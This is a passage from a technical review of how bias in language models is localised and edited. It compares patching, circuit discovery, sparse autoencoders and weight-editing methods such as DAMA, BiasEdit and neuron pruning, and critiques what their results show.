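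For hidden states, a peak at the last layer is almost inevitable, so it doesn't show where a stereotype is located in the model. If the patch covers every position, the rise towards the output may be mostly due to the gradient estimate improving as fewer non-linear steps remain.

The two pairs' scores differed in sign. Stereotype routing gave consistently negative scores in the late layers, which Tumurchuluun and colleagues interpret as these layers steering the answer away from the stereotype. But inserting activations from a story about a struggling grandson should lower the score of "grandfather" in any model that follows the story. Neither pair changes only the demographic word, so neither tests the early-MLP claim in other languages.

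That layer profile is an average, but the study's other methods give more detail about categories and languages. Probe accuracy varied more between categories than between languages, and was highest for socioeconomic status and lowest for sexual orientation. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into thousands of features, and removed features one at a time. They called a feature language-agnostic if the standard deviation of its effects on bias across languages was less than half their average size. Between 6% and 18% of features passed this test, depending on the autoencoder, but none passed the same test across social categories.

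This suggests that components carry over between languages more often than between groups, but "none" is less striking than it sounds because two of the four autoencoders had practically no average effect on bias. Measurement noise alone can push the ratio above one half when effects are that small. The language test also covered only English, Spanish and Dutch, all European languages with plenty of training text.

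### Three methods on the same prompts

Results agree more closely when the method changes but the prompts stay the same. Chintam and colleagues looked for the ten attention heads in GPT-2 small that contribute most to gendered pronouns. They replaced the profession with "man" or "woman" throughout.

The first method is ordinary patching, applied to one head at a time and scored by the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities. The second, automated circuit discovery, checks each edge in turn and deletes it if its removal changes the difference between the pronouns' probabilities by less than 0.01. The third learns a mask over all 144 heads at once, with an objective that rewards large changes to the pronoun prediction but penalises the number of heads used and any other change to the model's predictions.

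Five heads appeared in all three lists. If each method had picked ten heads at random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.05. Four of the heads chosen by the learned mask were in neither of the other lists, perhaps because only that method is designed to leave the other predictions unchanged. Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers.

This is the best evidence in the literature that patching for bias can repeatedly identify the same components. It shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the search procedure. But all three methods used the same model, prompts, replacement words and patched position, so any distortion from swapping "nurse" for "man" would affect all three lists alike. Vig and colleagues had found heads in earlier layers of the same model when they used WinoBias sentences.

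### Stretches of layers or single components

Fine-tuning also tests whether the result repeats, because it can change a model's weights while leaving the bias in place. Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Shakespeare and report that the bias stayed the same but the important edges changed noticeably. Prama and colleagues found that GPT-2 small kept 92% of its top edges for "us" after training on Shakespeare, while Llama-2 kept 2%.

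Some of these figures are hard to interpret as changes in how the model works. After training meant to reduce the bias, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "us", yet it kept 84% of the top edges for "us" and "them" combined. Small shifts in score may be enough to change such rankings. Results measured by layer were far steadier. Yahia and colleagues found nearly the same curves before and after instruction tuning, even though instruction tuning usually changes a model's behaviour more than training on Shakespeare does.

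The evidence that studies agree is therefore much stronger for ranges of layers than for individual components, but only when the studies patch comparable things at comparable positions. For single-word professions and identities, early MLP layers stand out at the demographic word under both noise and swaps, in several models and for race as well as gender. Late attention heads stand out at the end of the sentence. The edge rankings pool all positions, and even their layer ranges don't match. The individual heads and edges found with one set of prompts poorly predict those found with another, unless the two sets are as closely related as those for stereotyped and factual gender.

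These studies don't report how well a ranking of edges repeats on the same task, so it remains uncertain how poor a guide one ranking is to another. An experimenter could check this by splitting the profession prompts into two random halves and ranking the edges separately on each. If the halves shared only 60% of their top edges, an overlap of 51% between "us" and "them" would mean that the model uses almost the same circuit for both.

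## Tests by editing the layers that patching points to

If early MLP layers produce stereotypes, changing their weights should reduce stereotyped output more, or damage the model's language ability less, than changing the weights of other layers. Several research groups made such edits after tracing. An edit to the weights affects every later prompt, while a patch lasts for one run. The results conflict, and few groups applied the same edit to other layers for comparison.

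### Early layers, edited at the occupation word

Cai and colleagues edited MLP layers 3 to 8. They adapted a method for changing facts, which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that turns an input vector into an output vector. From 5,980 sentences about 299 occupations, they recorded the input vectors at the last token of the occupation. They then searched for an output vector at layer 8 that would make "he" and "she" equally likely at the end of the sentence while keeping their combined probability the same. The change to a matrix $W_0$ is

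$$\Delta = (V^* - W_0E)\,E^\top\,(EE^\top + PP^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $E$ are the input vectors for occupations, and the columns of $V^*$ are the outputs the edit should produce for them. $P$ contains input vectors for other text, and the term $PP^\top$ keeps the edit from disturbing the outputs for that text. Cai and colleagues estimated $PP^\top$ from Wikipedia and spread the correction over the six layers.

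They then repeated the edit on six middle layers and six top layers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the probabilities of "he" and "she" on profession templates.

| Model | Unedited | Layers 3–8 | Middle layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama 7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama 13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Editing the early layers left the smallest gap in every model, though in Llama 13B editing the middle layers worked almost as well. Editing the top layers widened the gap on WinoBias and Winogender. In GPT-J, for example, the Winogender gap rose from 12.3 points in the unedited model to 21.0.

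The edit barely lowered the models' scores on ability tests, whichever layers it changed. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, Llama 7B scored 69.6% unedited and between 69.1% and 69.6% after the three edits. However, the figures for the middle layers of GPT-J look wrong. The accuracies on all seven ability tests match those of the unedited model to two decimal places, which is hard to believe of an edit that nearly halved the gap.

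Cai and colleagues report that their early-layer edit reduced bias by 71.4% on average, but the figures in their results table average about 59% over five models and three datasets. Part of the reduction in Llama 7B came from making both pronouns less likely. Their combined probability on the profession templates fell from 32% to 23%, which by itself narrows the gap between them. The profession templates also reuse the occupations from the edit. For ten occupations not used in the edit, the gap fell by about a third.

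This is the strongest support any edit gives the early-MLP claim, but the comparison is unfair to the top layers. All three versions took their input vectors from the occupation word. In the top-layer version, the search for a balanced output was so close to the end of the network that only one or two attention layers remained to carry any change at "nurse" to the last word. An edit there would have difficulty reducing the bias even if the upper MLP layers at the last word produced most of it. Also, GPT-J is the only one of the five edited models that Cai and colleagues had traced.

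### Upper layers, edited at the last word

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the upper layers of the same Llama 7B model, but took their input vectors from the last token of the prompt. Their method, DAMA, first searches for MLP outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". It then finds the directions in the layer's output that vary most closely with these pronouns and removes them from the second matrix:

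$$W' = (I - P_C)\,W$$

Here $P_C$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those directions, so $I - P_C$ keeps everything else. The edit removed 256 dimensions from the output of each of nine layers (21 to 29 of 32).

The coefficient for stereotypes fell from 0.235 to −0.005. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 26.1 to 28.9 on Wikipedia text, and accuracy on question-answering tests changed by at most one percentage point. Editing the upper layers therefore removed nearly all of the measured stereotype, although Cai and colleagues had found upper-layer edits ineffective in the same model. The two methods differ in several ways, but the choice of token is an obvious explanation for the conflicting results.

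The effect was weaker outside the profession prompts. On StereoSet, the share of gender pairs where the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell only from 71.9% to 69.3%. In the 65-billion-parameter model, the stereotype coefficient fell by about a quarter, while accuracy on a set of easy science questions dropped from 73.9% to 67.7%.

The edit also removed most of the factual gender that the choice of layers was supposed to protect. The factual coefficient in the 7B model fell from 0.320 to 0.038, so a word like "king" would have much less influence on the pronoun. The upper layers may carry less factual gender than the early ones, but the directions that DAMA removed evidently carried both factual and stereotypical gender.

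Limisiewicz and colleagues didn't try DAMA on the early layers, so their results can't show whether early or upper layers are better to edit. They did vary how many upper layers they edited, and including the last two worsened both bias and perplexity. This fits their trace, where the last MLP layers weakly counteracted the bias.

### A trace that stressed lower layers and edits that favoured upper ones

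Xu and colleagues report the clearest mismatch between tracing and editing results. In GPT-2 medium, tracing found the strongest MLP effect at layer 5, but edits worked best near the top of the model. Their method, BiasEdit, trains small networks to convert gradients from a pair of StereoSet sentences into a change in the MLP weights. The training loss favours equal probabilities for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence, and a second term penalises any change in the probability of a meaningless version.

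They tried the first three and the last three blocks of four models, separately and together, and reported the best result for each. The stereotype score below is the share of gender pairs for which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50% is ideal. The language score is the share of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| Model | Blocks edited | Stereotype score | Change in language score (points) |
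|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Last three | 65.6% to 49.4% | −8.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Second to last | 69.3% to 48.6% | −4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Last three | 70.2% to 46.2% | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last two | 72.3% to 49.2% | −13.4 |

The paper's phrase "little to no impact" understates these drops in performance. Editing the first blocks reduced performance even more, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. Xu and colleagues suggest that the bottom layers handle basic features such as syntax and common word associations, while the upper layers handle meaning. A change at the bottom passes through every later block, so it may grow along the way and disrupt the upper blocks.

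The explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the trace to be wrong. A layer can supply the stereotype and still be a bad place to edit because it also supplies much else. But the experiment didn't test the traced peak, since the first three blocks are layers 0 to 2 and none of the reported edits touched layer 5. The trace also covered only GPT-2 medium, and it found strong effects in the upper layers too, at the token before the stereotyped word.

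BiasEdit computes each weight change from a batch of the test pairs, so the scores mainly measure whether an edit can correct the sentences that produced it. When the researchers replaced the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words with synonyms, the edit moved Mistral's gender score from 48.2% to 58.2%, further from the ideal. An edit near the output may adjust particular words without removing the association behind them.

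### Fine-tuning the located components

Edits like these are meant to make a layer produce a specific output. In fine-tuning, the experimenter chooses only which weights can change, and training determines how they change.

Prakash and Lee fine-tuned either MLP layers 1 to 4 or 100 attention heads that ranked highly in their search, using 18,380 sentences with swapped gender words. Before training, all three models preferred the stereotyped pronoun in at least 99% of profession prompts. The paper describes this score as the share of anti-stereotyped preferences, but the figures only make sense as the share of stereotyped ones. Training the MLP layers cut the share to 68% in Mistral-7B, but left it at 99% in LLaMA-3-8B and 100% in LLaMA-2-7B. Training the attention heads cut it to 69% in Mistral-7B and 65% in LLaMA-3-8B, but hardly changed it in LLaMA-2-7B.

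The patching results didn't predict this difference, since replacing the outputs of MLP layers 1 to 5 had reversed the pronoun about equally often in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The number of trained weights doesn't explain it either, since it was about 880 million in both models. Prakash and Lee didn't train any other layers as a control or measure whether the training harmed language ability, and they present the experiment mainly as a way to build intuition.

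Chintam and colleagues included better controls, though they studied attention heads rather than MLP layers. For each search method, they fine-tuned only the ten heads it had selected in GPT-2 small, using natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. For comparison, they also fine-tuned ten random heads that no method had selected, the last four attention layers, and the whole model. The table gives the percentage improvement over the original model, averaged over five training runs. Negative numbers mean the model got worse.

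| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads found by patching | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | −16.6 |
| Ten heads found by a learned mask | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −17.5 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −17.0 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | −12.6 |
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −44.2 |

On CrowS-Pairs, only editing the located heads helped. Editing the last four attention layers, which contain most of those heads, did not help, so the advantage seems to depend on which heads are selected and not just on their depth. On WinoBias, editing random heads worked slightly better than editing the located ones, and editing the last four layers worked much better than either. Chintam and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the benchmarks, which may measure different forms of bias that the model represents in different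 places.

Training the located heads worsened perplexity by about 17%, as did training random heads. Training all 48 heads in the last four layers worsened it by less. All of these did much less harm than training the whole model because they changed fewer weights, not because the right heads were chosen.

### Neurons selected by their response

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, chose what to remove without patching. They ran models on pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic word, such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and the same sentence with "Muslim". For each MLP neuron $i$, they averaged its activation over all token positions in each prompt and took the absolute difference, then averaged over the set of pairs $P$:

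$$\text{BiasScore}_i = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left| \mu\left(a_{i,p}^{(1)}\right) - \mu\left(a_{i,p}^{(2)}\right) \right|$$

They then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, at most 40 at a time, in two small Llama 3.2 models and in Salamandra-2B, which was trained on a lot of Spanish text.

The average score was highest in the last layer for every model, language and category. The score measures how strongly a neuron responds to the change of word, not how the neuron affects the answer, so this result doesn't contradict the early-MLP claim. In the last layer, a neuron's activity at "Muslim" can affect only the prediction of the next word, but it still counts towards the average.

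Zeroing the neurons changed the bias erratically. On multiple-choice questions about religion that don't contain enough information to answer, zeroing 20 neurons in the 3B model cut its lean towards the stereotype from 6.0% to 1.5%. On questions that do contain enough information, the lean reversed from 3.8% to −1.7%. Zeroing only five neurons slightly increased both. In the 1B model, zeroing five neurons reduced the lean on questions without enough information and increased it on questions with enough, while zeroing 40 increased both.

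Martra and colleagues blame the absolute value in their score, which selects both neurons that promote the stereotype and neurons that oppose it. They contrast this with earlier work on BERT that picked neurons by the direction of their effect and consistently weakened stereotyped completions.

Across four edits, the 1B model kept an average of 99.5% of its performance on general tests. Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. But 40 neurons are 0.03% of those in the model's MLP layers, and removing 40 random neurons might do just as little harm. They didn't include that control, which would also show how much the bias scores move after any small change.

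### Whether tracing predicts where edits to facts work

No bias study has checked, prompt by prompt, whether the layer with the strongest trace is also the best one to edit. Hase and colleagues did this for the facts they had traced in GPT-J. They replaced correct answers with false ones, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, using ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues developed together with their trace. Hase and colleagues repeated each edit at nine layers and measured how much the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

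At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8%.

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME on average achieved at least 96% of the possible rise at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for a trace to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the trace never added more than about three percentage points. It added most when the edit imitated the trace by training the model to give the right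 answer despite noise on the subject.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows which layers carry the information on a given prompt, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They still see some value in the traces, because tracing had singled out the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. For facts, the trace was a better guide to the token than to the layer, which makes it more important that Cai and colleagues edited the top layers using the occupation word.

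Later tests have given mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the strength of the trace and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working beyond the layers where the trace was strong. These correlations describe the overall pattern across layers, so even the result for LLaDA doesn't show that the trace can be used to find the best layer for editing an individual fact.

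Part of the difficulty is that the layer where tracing locates a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. An edit to the weights has to work for all three wordings, so it can't target a different layer for each one.

### What a successful or failed edit can show

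An edit can remove a stereotype even if the trace hasn't found its source. In the imaginary model A, where an early MLP layer supplies the stereotype and attention in layer 20 passes it on, an experimenter could edit the MLP in layer 22 to cancel the preference at the last word. The two pronouns would become equally likely and the rest of the model would work as before, but the early layer would still supply the stereotype.

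This can happen in real models too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at a chosen location. The best edits could change the behaviour as effectively as training the whole model, even at random locations. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

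Comparing layers is more informative, but only if the editing method has the same chance of success at each one. At each layer, the method should target the word where that layer can affect the answer, and it should change the weights by a similar amount. The comparison should also report any loss of language ability alongside the reduction in bias. Otherwise, a method that works better on early or late layers will seem to confirm that the bias originates there. The edits by Cai and colleagues and Limisiewicz and colleagues may be an example of this.

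A failed edit is just as hard to interpret. The layer may supply so much other information about a word that removing the stereotype damages the model's language, or other components may make up for the change. The training may also have failed to find a useful change. In LLaMA-3-8B, for instance, Prakash and Lee had already shown by patching that different outputs from the early MLP layers would change the model's preference. Fine-tuning almost the same layers didn't produce such outputs, and that failure is stronger evidence about the training than about where the stereotype comes from.
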